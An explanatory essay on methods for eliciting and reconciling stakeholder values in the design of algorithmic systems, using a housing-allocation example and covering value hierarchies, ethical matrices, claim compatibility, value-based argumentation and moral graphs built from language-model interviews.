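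All the rules that use reasons assume that if people weigh their values before choosing, those values will appear in their explanations. The idea comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when you deliberate. Haidt would object that people often judge first and find reasons later. The MC rule also penalizes omissions heavily. In Rosa's example, one omission from a short sentence lowered a value's score by 60 points. The business students who forgot half their own objectives would also have lost many points under this rule.

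### How well the estimates matched human judgment

Two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They made 1,047 comparisons, and 766 remained after the researchers removed the "I do not know" answers. Both evaluators judged 269 of the same pairs and agreed on only 122 of them (kappa 0.247). On those 122 pairs, the method that combined choices with reasons matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone.

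That comparison favoured the combined method in two ways. The researchers picked pairs on which the methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller across all pairs. The evaluators also read the written reasons, and if they relied heavily on those reasons, any method that did so too would look good. Counting values in the reasons (rule M) did almost as well as the combined method, so the points people assigned added little. MO did slightly worse than the choices alone.

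The choices also couldn't show how much people valued cost-effectiveness, because the starting table linked it to all six options. It scored 100 however people divided their points, and rule C ranked it first or joint first for everyone. When the researchers used only the reasons people gave, leadership ranked first on average. A housing office that linked "fairness" to every proposal would likewise find that every applicant put fairness first.

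### Whom to ask again

A conflict can mean that the software misread a reason, or that the person's choice and reason really don't fit. Asking her can settle which it is, but there may not be time to ask everyone. Liscio and colleagues therefore proposed starting with the people whose two rankings differ most, and they measured the difference with the Kemeny distance:

d = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |cⱼₖ − mⱼₖ|

where cⱼₖ is 1 if the choices put value *j* above value *k*, −1 if they put it below, and 0 if the two are tied, and mⱼₖ is the same for the reasons. A pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the two rankings put them in opposite orders, and 1 if only one ranking has a tie.

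Rosa's choices rank a short wait first, planning second and safety third. Her reason mentions only planning, so planning ranks first and the other two tie. Short wait and planning are in the opposite order in the two rankings, which adds 2 to the distance, and the tie adds 1, for a total of 3 out of a possible 6.

A language model first learns to recognise values from reasons that people have already labelled. The method then goes through a cycle:

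1. The model labels everyone else's reasons.
2. The software ranks each person's values once from the choices and once from the reasons, and calculates the distance.
3. It asks the people with the largest distances whether it has understood their reasons correctly.
4. The model learns from the corrections, and the cycle starts again.

The experiment simulated the third step by looking up labels that the annotators had assigned earlier, instead of asking participants questions. The experiment began with labels for 10% of the available participants and added 39 people, about 5%, in each round. The researchers compared this approach with choosing people at random and with choosing the reasons for which the model's predictions were least certain.

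The new strategy had no clear advantage. All three ways of choosing brought the model close to its best F1 score of 0.64 once it had learned from about 30% of the reasons. A score of 1 would mean that it found every value and added no false ones. The strategy tended to pick people who had written very little, because values they hadn't mentioned were tied in one ranking and not in the other. A third of Rosa's distance comes from such a tie rather than from a contradiction. Large distances were also common, and the average was 8 out of a possible 20 for five values.

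The housing office could count only the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, not ties. It could then ask Rosa, "You gave most of your points to ranking by years waited, but you wrote about planning. Would you still choose that ranking if you had to wait longer but knew the date?" Her answer would correct the estimate even if it didn't help the software interpret other people's answers.

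### A wildfire app that existed only as sketches

In January 2025, fires destroyed more than 16,000 buildings in and around Altadena, Pasadena and Pacific Palisades in Los Angeles County. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues, 2026) studied a proposed phone app that would estimate each property's fire risk from residents' photographs of their homes, satellite images, weather records and other data. At the time, the app consisted of eight sketched screens and some scenarios. One screen showed a made-up score of 72 out of 100, give or take 10 points, and other screens explained the score and suggested actions such as trimming shrubs.

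The study used a convergent design. Seven residents joined a 90-minute online town hall in December 2025, where four discussions alternated with presentations and parts of a 31-question survey. Another 23 people watched the recorded presentation and filled in the same survey by mid-March 2026, for a total of 30. Each person could claim a $20 gift card.

Two-thirds of the 30 said they would be likely or very likely to use the app. They were more positive about the risk score (3.87 out of 5 for usefulness) than about having software analyse their property (3.30 for comfort). Of the 28 who answered a question about their concerns, 18 (64.3%) chose privacy or data security and 12 chose accuracy or uncertainty. Of the 29 who answered a question about what might stop them from following the app's advice, 19 (65.5%) chose cost, 12 chose time, and 11 chose restrictions on the property, such as homeowners'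 association rules. Only one doubted that the advice would reduce the risk.

The answers about fairness show why it helps to have both kinds of evidence. In the survey, 76.7% rated the app as somewhat or very fair across neighbourhoods, so a team with only that figure might have considered the question settled. People at the town hall would consider the app fair if it took into account things like vacant lots, wind, oily eucalyptus trees and neighbours who neglect their yards. Most of these wouldn't appear in a photograph of one house, and the sketches didn't show whether the app would consider them.

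Hosseini and colleagues turned the findings into an "AI Value Map" in five steps:

1. Find related patterns in the survey answers, correlations, written comments and discussions.
2. Group them under a value.
3. Summarise the evidence, keeping quotations that add something the numbers miss.
4. Write one or more design requirements.
5. State what may happen if the designers ignore them.

The map's nine rows cover a focus on preparedness rather than alarm, residents' authority to act, clear explanations, guidance on photographs, up-to-date conditions, reasons to keep using the app, fairness across neighbourhoods, trust in institutions, and privacy. Some, such as guidance on photographs, are practical needs that few people would call values, but a designer needs to know about them too. The row on authority to act includes the 65.5% who mentioned cost, and it requires the app to show each suggestion's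 expense, effort and permissions and to list free or cheap actions first.

Other rows have weaker support. The researchers tested 66 correlations between survey answers, and 21 remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The strongest (0.752) was between wanting to use the app and wanting to save or share the result. It is listed in the map as evidence for making results easy to save, but people who like an app will probably say yes to both questions, and the correlation doesn't show that a save button would make anyone return to the app.

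### From a worry about privacy to a requirement

The study traces its privacy row step by step.

| Step | What the study records |
|---|---|
| Survey answers | 18 of 28 people chose privacy or data security, and 11 chose how the app would use their photographs |
| Written comment | Someone might sell the information to insurance companies |
| Interpretation | Residents need visible limits on the use of their data |
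| Requirements | Explain the use, storage and deletion of data before anyone uploads a photograph; let people view and delete what the app has stored; share nothing with third parties without separate consent |
| If ignored | People may refuse to upload photographs or stop using the app |

This trail lets a reader object to a particular step. For example, the survey answers show that privacy worried people, but not what would reassure them. Some of the 18 might accept a delete button, while others might want their photographs never to leave the phone. The researchers chose the remedy, and nobody asked the 18 whether it was enough.

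The row also mixes fewer kinds of evidence than the study's design suggests, because the figures and the comment all come from the survey. The seven town hall participants answered the privacy question after three group discussions, so they may have influenced one another's answers. The paper quotes the comment in two slightly different wordings. The difference is harmless here, but a value map should link each quotation to the original record so that readers can check it.

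One resident hoped to use the app to keep the house in a condition that insurers like and so avoid losing cover, while others feared that insurers would use the same information against them. About 23% would share their result with an insurer, while 57% would share it with neighbours. The researchers' answer was to keep the app separate from insurers by default and let residents export their own records. This would help both groups as long as sharing remained voluntary. If an insurer started asking every customer for the report, a homeowner who refused might seem to have something to hide.

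The sample can't show what county residents think. Even if the 28 people had been a random sample, the true share worried about privacy could be between about 46% and 79%. The researchers recruited through community networks and social media and especially encouraged residents of the three fire-hit communities to take part, but only three respondents lived in Pasadena and none in Altadena or Pacific Palisades. More than four in five had never had to evacuate or suffered property damage in a wildfire. People who had lost their homes might have cared more about evacuation or rebuilding and less about photographs.

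One researcher did the main coding, and the paper reports no check by an independent second coder. The research team wrote the requirements, and nobody has tested them in a working app. Hosseini and colleagues call them provisional and plan to refine them with residents. With a few phone calls, the housing office could ask the applicants whose words it used if anything is missing from its draft requirements.

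### Moral foundations scores and interviews together

The wildfire study didn't use a moral foundations scale, so it can't show how general moral concerns relate to what people want from the app. Two searches of a large preprint archive in October 2026 found no study that both surveyed an AI system's stakeholders with such a scale and interviewed them. The searches could have missed work published only in journals.

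Some studies come close. *D3CODE* (2024) had people label offensive text and then fill in the MFQ-2, which links their scores to their labels but not to any explanation of their reasons. Mun and colleagues came closer by having the same 197 people fill in a moral foundations questionnaire and write down why they would accept or reject AI systems. But participants answered in a sentence or two on a form, so the researchers couldn't ask them what they meant.

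Mun and colleagues also left the questionnaire out of their main text, which focuses on the written reasons. They dropped loyalty from their analysis of those reasons because it came up so rarely. Someone with a high loyalty score might therefore never mention loyalty when she judges an AI system, and a joint display would show her case as discordant. She may think loyalty has nothing to do with the system, or it may affect her judgment without her noticing. An interviewer could pick ten people with high loyalty scores and ask whose side they think the AI would be on.

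## Recording claims and testing which are compatible

Thirty interviews and a few workshops can give the housing office hundreds of demands, in forms as different as a poker chip on a gameboard and a remark about someone's mother. The office has to write them all down in the same way before it can find out which ones conflict. It needs one record for each claim, rather than one row for each value as in the wildfire study's map, because people who share a value can want opposite things.

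| Field | Rosa's claim |
|---|---|
| Who makes it | Rosa, nine years on the list, speaking for herself |
| Demand | New ranking rules apply only to people who join the list after the office announces them |
| Situations | Any change to how the office ranks applicants, unless someone is in serious danger |
| Value | Being able to plan |
| Reason | She turned down a job in another city to keep her place |
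| Evidence | Her interview, including her correction of the interviewer's summary |
| Strength of the evidence | One person, who confirmed it two weeks later; nobody has asked other applicants |
| How firmly she holds it | Firmly |
| What would satisfy her | The old rules still decide her place, and she has them in writing |

The strength of the evidence and the firmness of the claim need separate rows, because a caseworker may refuse to give up a claim that none of her colleagues share, while 300 applicants may agree with Rosa without caring very much. Without the row on situations, Rosa's claim would falsely appear to conflict with every claim about danger.

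The last row should describe something an outsider can check. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) breaks values down into criteria and then into signs that a system meets them. A sign can be a measurement (such as an error rate), a practice (such as a complaints procedure) or a document (such as a statement of how long the system keeps data). Rosa asks for a practice and a document.

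Some claims can't be checked this way yet. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes hard goals, which a system must satisfy, from soft goals, which express qualitative concerns such as autonomy or discomfort. An applicant who wants the office to treat her with respect has stated a soft goal. Nobody can say whether a design satisfies it until someone asks her what would be enough.

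### Value hierarchies

A value hierarchy has a value at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is something the system should do, or a property it should have, to respect the value in a particular setting. In Aizenberg and van den Hoven's example, stakeholders take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. Each norm leads to a design requirement. For consent, the system must get explicit permission before it processes anyone's data, and for confidentiality, it must use homomorphic encryption, which lets software compute with data that stay encrypted.

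Rosa's claim could produce this hierarchy:

| Value | Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to plan | The rules don't change for people already on the list | The software ranks each applicant by the rules in force when she joined |
| Being able to plan | People know which rules apply to them | The office sends each applicant a copy of her rules |

Neither step down the hierarchy is a deduction. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) describes the step from value to norm as a "counts-as" relation, which holds only in a given context. For Rosa, keeping the old rules counts as letting her plan, but a couple expecting a baby might need a date to be able to plan.

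In the other direction, each requirement exists for the sake of a norm, and Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four things this can mean. The requirement may be a means to the norm, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible without contributing to it directly, or the removal of an obstacle to it. Storing Rosa's joining date is an example of the third. It lets the office keep the old rules for her, but the office could still rank her by the new ones.

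Sending out the rules is a job for the office, not the software. Aizenberg and van den Hoven's requirements can cover this because they can be social as well as technical. *Governance by Glass-Box* aims for requirements that concern only a system's inputs and outputs, so that observers can monitor its behaviour without seeing inside it. That makes checking easier, but it would exclude the half of Rosa's claim about sending out the rules.

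The value at the top may also have several meanings. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in *Design for values* (2024), describes three conceptions of privacy with different consequences for design. For a doctor's letter about damp, privacy as secrecy would mean collecting as little as possible and deleting the letter after use. Privacy as control would let the applicant decide who reads it. The third conception would let information go only where people would find it fitting, so a medical assessor could read the letter but the future neighbours could not. A report on one of Van de Poel's lectures, the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), proposes adding a level for such choices to his diagram, which has none.

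The lecture's main example was housing for hens. The value was animal welfare, one norm was enough living space, and one requirement was at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. Someone in the audience asked whether a person who cared about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question mattered but said his approach didn't cover it. A values hierarchy for the city's housing software would likewise leave out the view that the city should build more homes instead of buying software to rank people.

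Van de Poel also suggested drawing a hierarchy for each stakeholder and comparing them to find where the stakeholders disagree. A caseworker and an auditor may both value accountability and agree that somebody must answer for every placement. Their dispute is then much smaller than "discretion against explanation", because they disagree only at the bottom of the hierarchy, where the auditor requires a written reason and the caseworker thinks a name is enough.

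However, a hierarchy covers one value at a time and doesn't show what problems a requirement causes elsewhere. If Rosa keeps the old rules and newcomers get new ones, the office will have two lists, and her hierarchy doesn't determine which list the next tenant should come from.

### The ethical matrix

An ethical matrix shows several groups at once. Ben Mepham introduced it in 1994 for decisions about food and farming. Each row is a group with a stake in the decision, and each column is a principle. Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues (2006), in *Ethical Matrix Manual*, use well-being, autonomy and fairness as the standard columns, and each cell states what respecting that principle would mean for that group. A matrix for the housing case might look like this:

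| | Well-being | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in unsafe homes | A move before anyone gets hurt | A choice between flats | Need counts for more than years |
| Applicants long on the list | An end to overcrowding | Being able to plan | The rules stay the same |
| Existing tenants | Family close enough to help | A say in changes to the building | Credit for years of rent |
| Caseworkers | A manageable caseload | Freedom to override the ranking | No blame for the software's mistakes |

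An official who reads down the fairness column can see that four groups use the word to mean four different things. An empty cell can also be informative. In *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems*, Muhlenbach (2020) filled in a matrix for software that recommends music from independent record labels. The labels' cell for diversity reads "not concerned" because many of them specialise in one kind of music.

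The columns can change. For a matrix on the Norwegian fishing industry, discussions with fishermen, consumers and others led to dignity and justice replacing autonomy and fairness. That matrix had seven rows, including one for future generations. Each additional row makes a matrix harder to use, and according to the manual, most users have found it practical to stop at four groups.

Users often score each cell from −2 to +2 for how a proposal would affect it. Suppose putting danger first scores +2 for the well-being of people in unsafe homes, −1 for long-waiting applicants' ability to plan, and −1 for tenants who want family nearby. The total is 0, the same as for changing nothing. Mepham and colleagues call adding up the scores "a serious misuse" of the matrix, because the scores are rough and the cells don't carry equal weight. Harms and benefits may not cancel out even within one cell,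 since many people consider a duty not to harm stronger than a duty to help.

Schroeder and Palmer (2003), in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, agree that the matrix is good at finding relevant facts but object that it offers no way to weigh them. They consider three remedies. Counting good and bad effects ignores how severe each one is and favours the view that only consequences matter. Ranking the principles in advance would also favour one moral theory, and people would never agree on the ranking. The third remedy, discussion among stakeholders followed by a vote if necessary, is the only one they consider workable.

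The lack of weights matters little for a value map, because others do the weighing. A bigger problem is that each cell records a single opinion for a whole group. Rosa's cell contains the demand that the rules stay the same, but she would accept new rules for new people, while others who have waited as long might not.

A matrix also can't show whether a design satisfies all its cells. In the music example, listeners want recommendations that suit their tastes, while artists want the same chance of being recommended however popular they are. Muhlenbach's software recommends music that is neither too close to nor too far from what a listener already likes, and can steer listeners towards artists who are rarely recommended. He presents this as a way to respect values that had seemed contradictory. It may help lesser-known artists, but it doesn't give every artist the same chance, so it satisfies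 the artists' cell only if the cell is read loosely.

### Formal value taxonomies

A computer needs a more exact representation than a table of phrases. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) defines a value taxonomy as a triple (*N*, *E*, *I*). *N* is a set of nodes, and *E* is a set of arrows from general nodes to more specific ones, with no loops. *I* assigns nodes an importance, for example from −1 (opposed) to 1 (most important). Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness". Others are properties that software can check, and these may appear only at the ends of branches.

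Their running example is uHelp, an app through which people ask one another for everyday help. A group of single parents understood fairness as balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking without offering. A community that supports older people rejected this, because it wanted older members to feel free to ask without volunteering. It took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy puts both meanings under "fairness", and each community decides how important each branch is.

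The importance of a general node must be an average of the importance of the nodes below it. This keeps the numbers consistent but can hide a dispute. Suppose "fairness" in the housing office has two branches, keeping to the queue and putting need first. Rosa gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the mother of the sick child gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both pairs average 0.5, so the two women have the same score for "fairness".

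To measure how well a system's behaviour fits a taxonomy, Osman and d'Inverno propose

alignment = Σ *I*(*p*) × *s*(*p*) / number of properties

where *s*(*p*) is the degree to which the behaviour satisfies property *p*. In their example, balanced give and take has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and even division of work has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9. The alignment is then (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

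That number is hard to interpret. Fully satisfying both properties would yield only 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than by their total importance. A community could also reach 0.475 by satisfying one property at 0.95 and the other at 0, which would leave a few volunteers with too much of the work. The value map should therefore list satisfaction for each property and leave out the average.

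The paper also contains a mistake in its formula for fairness. In the text, a member behaves fairly if she doesn't ask for help more often than she offers it. But the formula requires the number of requests divided by the number of offers to be greater than 1, and it counts a higher ratio as fairer, so someone who asked ten times and offered once would pass. Readers can catch the mistake because the definition is exact, but a computer applying the formula would have rewarded the members who asked for the most help relative to what they offered. Osman and d'Inverno expect stakeholders to agree on the labels and engineers to write the properties, so the stakeholders should at least see a few cases that pass and a few that fail.

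### What makes claims compatible

With its claims on record, the office can define compatibility exactly. Let *S*(*c*) be the set of feasible designs that satisfy claim *c*. Claims *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are compatible if

*S*(*c*₁) ∩ *S*(*c*₂) ∩ … ∩ *S*(*c*ₙ) ≠ ∅

which means that at least one feasible design belongs to all the sets.

Suppose the office will fill 100 homes next year. One group demands at least 40 for people in danger, another at least 40 for those who have waited longest, and a third at least 40 for applicants with local ties. Meeting any two of these claims takes 80 homes, so each pair is compatible, but meeting all three takes 120, which is more than the office can fill.

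The claims can still all be met if some people count towards more than one. A home for someone who is both in danger and local counts twice, so 100 homes reach a total of 120 if 20 go to people who count towards two claims and the other 80 to people who count towards one. Ten people who count towards all three would also be enough. Whether the claims conflict depends partly on who is on the list, which the office can look up. If only 12 applicants count towards two claims and none towards three, the total can't exceed 112.

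A ranking rule that satisfies all three groups in a year with 25 such applicants may not do so the next, so each claim should make clear whether it applies every year or on average.

A table of pairs would not show the conflict, since it would mark all three pairs as compatible. The diagram by Yurrita and colleagues, which borrows its layout from Schwartz's circle of values, has the same limitation. It puts privacy next to security and opposite explainability, which helps a team notice likely tensions, but positions on a circle can't represent three claims that conflict only when combined.

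### Finding the smallest conflict

When 20 claims are incompatible, people need to know which ones cause the problem. A minimal conflicting set is a set of incompatible claims that become compatible if any one of them is removed. The three demands for 40 homes form such a set when too few applicants overlap.

Testing every combination would take too long, because 20 claims have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million combinations in all. It is quicker for the office to start with all the claims and remove them one at a time. After each removal, the office leaves the claim out if the rest still conflict and puts it back if the rest are compatible. Once the office has tried every claim, those that remain form a minimal conflicting set.

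Suppose two more claims join the three shares. Caseworkers want to override the ranking without writing down why, and auditors want the true reason for every placement in writing. The office removes danger, then waiting time, then local ties, and the remaining claims still conflict after each removal. When it removes the caseworkers' claim, only the auditors' is left, and one claim can't conflict with itself, so the caseworkers' claim goes back in. The auditors' claim goes back in for the same reason, which shows that those two conflict. If the office had started by removing the caseworkers' claim, it would have ended with the three shares instead. Each run finds only one minimal conflicting set, so the office should repeat the test in different orders.

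At each step, someone must judge whether any design satisfies the remaining claims. For claims about shares of homes, this is arithmetic, but for claims about written reasons, it depends on what engineers can think of and what the office will pay for. Failing to find a design doesn't prove that none is possible, so the map should list the designs that the team considered.

### Why claims conflict

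Once the office has found a minimal conflicting set, it needs to identify the kind of conflict, because more information may settle some disputes but not others.

| Source of the conflict | Example | Evidence for it | Can it dissolve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different facts assumed | Tenants think newcomers get most flats, and applicants think tenants' relatives do | People change their claims when they accept the same figures | Yes |
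| Different meanings of a word | Two people demand "fairness", meaning the queue and need | They agree about actual cases once nobody uses the word | Sometimes, though another conflict may appear |
| Scarce resources | Three groups each want 40 of 100 homes | They would all accept a plan if there were 120 homes | Yes, with more homes or more overlap |
| Different priorities | Two people want both safety and a stable queue but rank them differently | They agree on facts and meanings but choose different families | Rarely, though they may compromise |
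| Demands opposed in principle | One person wants an official to decide every placement, and another wants officials to have no say | Neither gives way, whatever the facts or the number of homes | No |

An interviewer can test for these by changing one thing at a time. She gives both people the same figures, replaces the disputed word with a description of what each person means, and then asks them to imagine enough homes for everyone. A disagreement that remains after these steps is about priorities or principle. She can find out which by asking whether any case would make the person give way, as Rosa did for the child in hospital.

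Figures don't always settle a factual dispute. Mepham and colleagues point out that people may distrust evidence from a party with an interest in the outcome, such as a company that tests its own product. Tenants who suspect the office of favouring newcomers may not believe the office's own statistics. Letting both sides choose who does the counting would help.

Clarifying a word can also reveal a conflict. Yurrita and colleagues list eight definitions of fairness and note that some of them cannot all hold at once. Suppose the office has 20 homes, which it gives only to people living in danger, and 100 people apply from each of two districts. In the first district 30 applicants live in danger, and in the second 10 do. If everyone in danger has the same chance of a home, the first district gets 15 homes and the second gets 5. If each district gets 10, a person in danger has a one in three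 chance in the first district and is certain of a home in the second. Two officials who both asked for "equal treatment" could discover that they want different allocations.

Van de Poel also distinguishes conflicts between values from conflicts between people. A carmaker can save energy by making a car lighter, but a lighter car has less room for safety features, so even a designer working alone faces a conflict between saving energy and safety. Stakeholders add further disagreements, including about whether a value is relevant at all. For example, an applicant may think the office should not consider local ties at all, which is a stronger view than ranking them last.

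He describes four strategies for handling conflicts between values. The office could look for the best design overall, which requires a common scale for things like danger and years of waiting. It could instead satisfice, setting a minimum for each value and accepting any design that meets them all. If each of the three groups would settle for 30 homes, 90 of the 100 would be enough even if no home counted for more than one group.

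Respecification means looking for another adequate way to spell out the value. If "local ties" meant having relatives within a half-hour bus ride instead of in the same building, the number of people in danger who also count as local might rise from 5 to 25, and the three shares could be compatible. Finally, innovation means looking for a design that avoids the conflict. Repairing damp flats, for example, would leave fewer people in danger competing for a move.

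Respecification is easy to abuse, because any claim becomes compatible with the others if someone loosens it enough. Irena wanted her mother close by because of the stairs, so being a bus ride away might not help. Only the person who made the claim can say whether the new version still satisfies it, so the office should ask them and keep the original wording in the record.

### Value dams and value flows

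The office can also start from the features of a design instead of from the claims. Van de Poel describes a method for this, which he credits to a 2007 paper by Miller and colleagues. A value flow is a feature that most or all stakeholders want, and designers should usually include it. A value dam is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, and designers should avoid it. Imagine these answers from a survey of applicants and tenants:

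| Feature | In favour | Strongly against |
|---|---|---|
| A written reason for every placement | 88% | 1% |
| A public list with everyone's name and place | 72% | 4% |
| Checks of applicants' social media | 21% | 46% |

Written reasons are a flow, and checks of social media are a dam. The public list could be both. Most people want to see that nobody jumps the queue, but some of the 4% who strongly oppose the list may have fled a violent partner who could use it to find them. A team that counted a feature as a dam only when more than 10% strongly opposed it would publish their names. The office should therefore read the reasons behind strong opposition before it applies any threshold. Here, showing each applicant her own place and having auditors check the full list could address both concerns.

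The reasons for opposition matter just as much when it deserves less deference. If 12% of tenants strongly oppose letting in anyone from outside the district, treating that as a dam would give them a veto over other people's homes. The method also treats each feature separately. Reserving 40 homes for each of the three groups might be popular when the office asks about one group at a time, but the three flows together would need 120 homes, and there are only 100.

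Flows are still useful because people can support one feature for different reasons. Rosa may want written reasons to help her plan, and auditors may want them to help catch mistakes. Van de Poel uses John Rawls's term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people accept the same requirements without agreeing on the values behind them. He warns that a negotiated compromise may instead reflect the views of the most powerful stakeholders. The record helps to tell the two apart because it contains what each person wanted before the negotiation.

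### Arguments and audiences

When people disagree about priorities, the office can work out what follows from each ranking of values. It can do this with value-based argumentation, a method developed by the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, in which arguments attack one another and each argument promotes a value. An audience is anyone who ranks those values in a particular order. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The audience accepts an argument if no attack on it succeeds, or if other accepted arguments defeat every successful attacker.

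Take three arguments from the housing dispute:

| Argument | Value it promotes | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Queue: rank people by years waited, because they have planned around it | Being able to plan | Nothing |
| Letters: put people with a doctor's letter about their home first, because waiting makes them ill | Health | Queue |
| Access: doctors' letters put people without a regular doctor at a disadvantage | Equal treatment | Letters |

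A group of parents ranks health first, equal treatment second and planning last. The attack by Access on Letters fails for them because health outranks equal treatment, while the attack by Letters on Queue succeeds. They therefore accept Letters and reject Queue. They also accept Access as a real drawback that health outweighs.

The auditors rank equal treatment first, health second and planning last. For them, Access defeats Letters. Only Letters attacked Queue, so Queue stands and they accept ranking by years waited.

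Both audiences put health above being able to plan, yet they reach opposite conclusions about the queue because of the letters. An official who asked only whether people cared more about health or planning would have found full agreement and could not have explained the dispute. The office could offer a free medical assessment to any applicant who asks for one. Access would then no longer be an issue, and both audiences would accept a rule that puts illness first.

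*Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) turns this link between proposals and values into a score. It adapts definitions from Bench-Capon and colleagues, in which each rule comes with the values it promotes. It gives each value a utility based on how a society ranks the values, and adds up the utilities to compare whole sets of rules. This method produces an answer when someone has to choose, but it needs one ranking for everyone, and here the parents and the auditors rank the values differently.

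A fixed ranking of values can misrepresent even one person. Rosa put the queue ahead of a child's cough but not ahead of a child in hospital, so neither "health above planning" nor "planning above health" describes her. The analyst can split health into serious danger and lesser illness and rank them separately. Someone also has to decide which arguments attack which, and what value each one promotes. If an analyst had recorded Rosa's argument as promoting "a short wait", as the interviewer nearly did, her ranking would have led to the wrong verdict even though each step was valid. Researchers can take the rankings from interviews like hers, or ask people directly which of two values is wiser and draw the answers as a graph.

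## Moral graphs built from interviews by language models

In Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), participants judge which of two values is wiser in a given situation, and software draws their judgments as a graph. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents the method, which was designed to work out what a chatbot should consider when it answers a hard question. A language model interviews the participants, so hundreds can take part at once. OpenAI funded the project, and Lowe worked there during most of the project.

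### Values as things people attend to

The method needs descriptions of values that are precise enough for judging a chatbot's reply. Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that people use values as a language for evaluating options, calling one noble and another mundane. Following him, they define a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that isn't merely instrumental. Suppose you want a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend. It has to be open and quiet enough for a personal conversation. Only the second criterion is a value in this sense, because it reflects something you cherish about friendship.

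They call the things a person pays attention to when choosing "attentional policies". A policy is "constitutive" if the person considers attending to it part of living well. They define a value as a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. By this definition, "honesty" covers several values. One person checks how strong her evidence is, another looks for ways her words could mislead, and a third notices whether she fully means what she says.

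One of the questions in their trial came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and asked ChatGPT what to do. Researchers could record people's views on the answer in at least four ways:

| What they record | One person | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| A preference | Left-wing abortion policies | Right-wing abortion policies |
| A slogan or rule | "Pro-choice" | Do as the religious leader says |
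| A word for a value | Freedom | Authority |
| What the person attends to | Whether the reply lets the girl choose without pushing an agenda | Whether it helps her find people with more life experience |

A chatbot could meet both criteria in the last row by leaving the choice to the girl and suggesting that she talk to an older person she trusts, even though the first three rows look like a conflict.

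This definition is too narrow for a value map because it might leave out practical goods such as a short wait. The housing office could therefore use such descriptions to supplement its records of claims, but not to replace them.

The method also draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that when two values such as honesty and tact conflict, a "more comprehensive" value may explain when each should come first. Taylor adds that people can learn by moving from one value to another that corrects an error or omission in the first. Klingefjord and colleagues combine these ideas to define when one value is "wiser" than another. Value B is wiser than value A in a context if someone who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A there, because B clarifies what mattered about A or balances it with other important values. The definition doesn't depend on any ultimate principle, such as maximising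 pleasure.

### From a conversation to a card

Participants in the trial chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: the question about abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its response.

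If a participant replied with a slogan, the model could ask what good thing the slogan protected, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. The questions were meant to find out what the person had paid attention to. The model then wrote a value card with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to, and the participant could ask for changes to the card.

If the housing office had a chatbot that told applicants about new rules, Rosa's interview might lead to a card called "Kept promises", with this list:

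- promises the office made when someone joined the list
- plans people made because they relied on those promises
- ways to change the rules without breaking them

The software next looks for earlier cards that resemble the new one. It compares only the lists, because two people may give the same value different titles. The language model then decides whether a similar card expresses the same value. It is instructed to say yes only if someone following either card would attend to exactly the same things. If there is a match, the participant sees the earlier card instead of a new one. Asked afterwards, 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well.

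### From cards to a graph

The model also writes short descriptions of contexts, such as "when advising someone in distress". It looks for pairs of cards in which one could be a wiser version of the other, and writes a story about someone who moves to the wiser one. In one story, a person who relied on discipline felt exhausted and uninspired until they saw the power of curiosity during a chat about astronomy.

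Each participant reads three such stories and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the person in each became wiser. If most voters say yes, the software adds an edge, an arrow from the old value to the new one. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), its first report on the trial, explains that the software drops an edge if a substantial minority sees the change the other way round or if the answers vary too much.

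Formally, a moral graph is *G* = (*S*, *C*, *U*, *V*, *E*), where *S* is the set of scenarios, *C* the contexts, *U* the participants, *V* the value cards and *E* the edges. Each edge links two cards in one context. The process is a function from (*S*, *U*) to (*C*, *V*, *E*), so the researchers supply the scenarios and participants, and the process produces the contexts, value cards and edges.

To find the winning card in a context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm originally for ranking web pages. A card scores high if people consider it wiser than other cards that score high:

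score(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*n* + *d* × Σ score(*u*)/*L*(*u*)

Here *n* is the number of cards, the sum covers every card *u* with an edge to *v*, and *L*(*u*) is the number of edges leaving *u*. The constant *d* is usually 0.85. If a card has no outgoing edges, its score is divided equally among all the cards.

In an invented example, three cards apply to the context "when the office changes its rules". Someone who holds "Joining order" considers only who joined the list first. Thirty people think that person would become wiser by moving to "Kept promises", because the order mattered only as a promise that people relied on. Ten people think someone would become wiser by moving from "Kept promises" to "Promises and rescue", which also covers signs that waiting will seriously harm someone.

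| Card | Votes for it as the wiser card | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Joining order | 0 | 0.18 |
| Kept promises | 30 | 0.34 |
| Promises and rescue | 10 | 0.47 |

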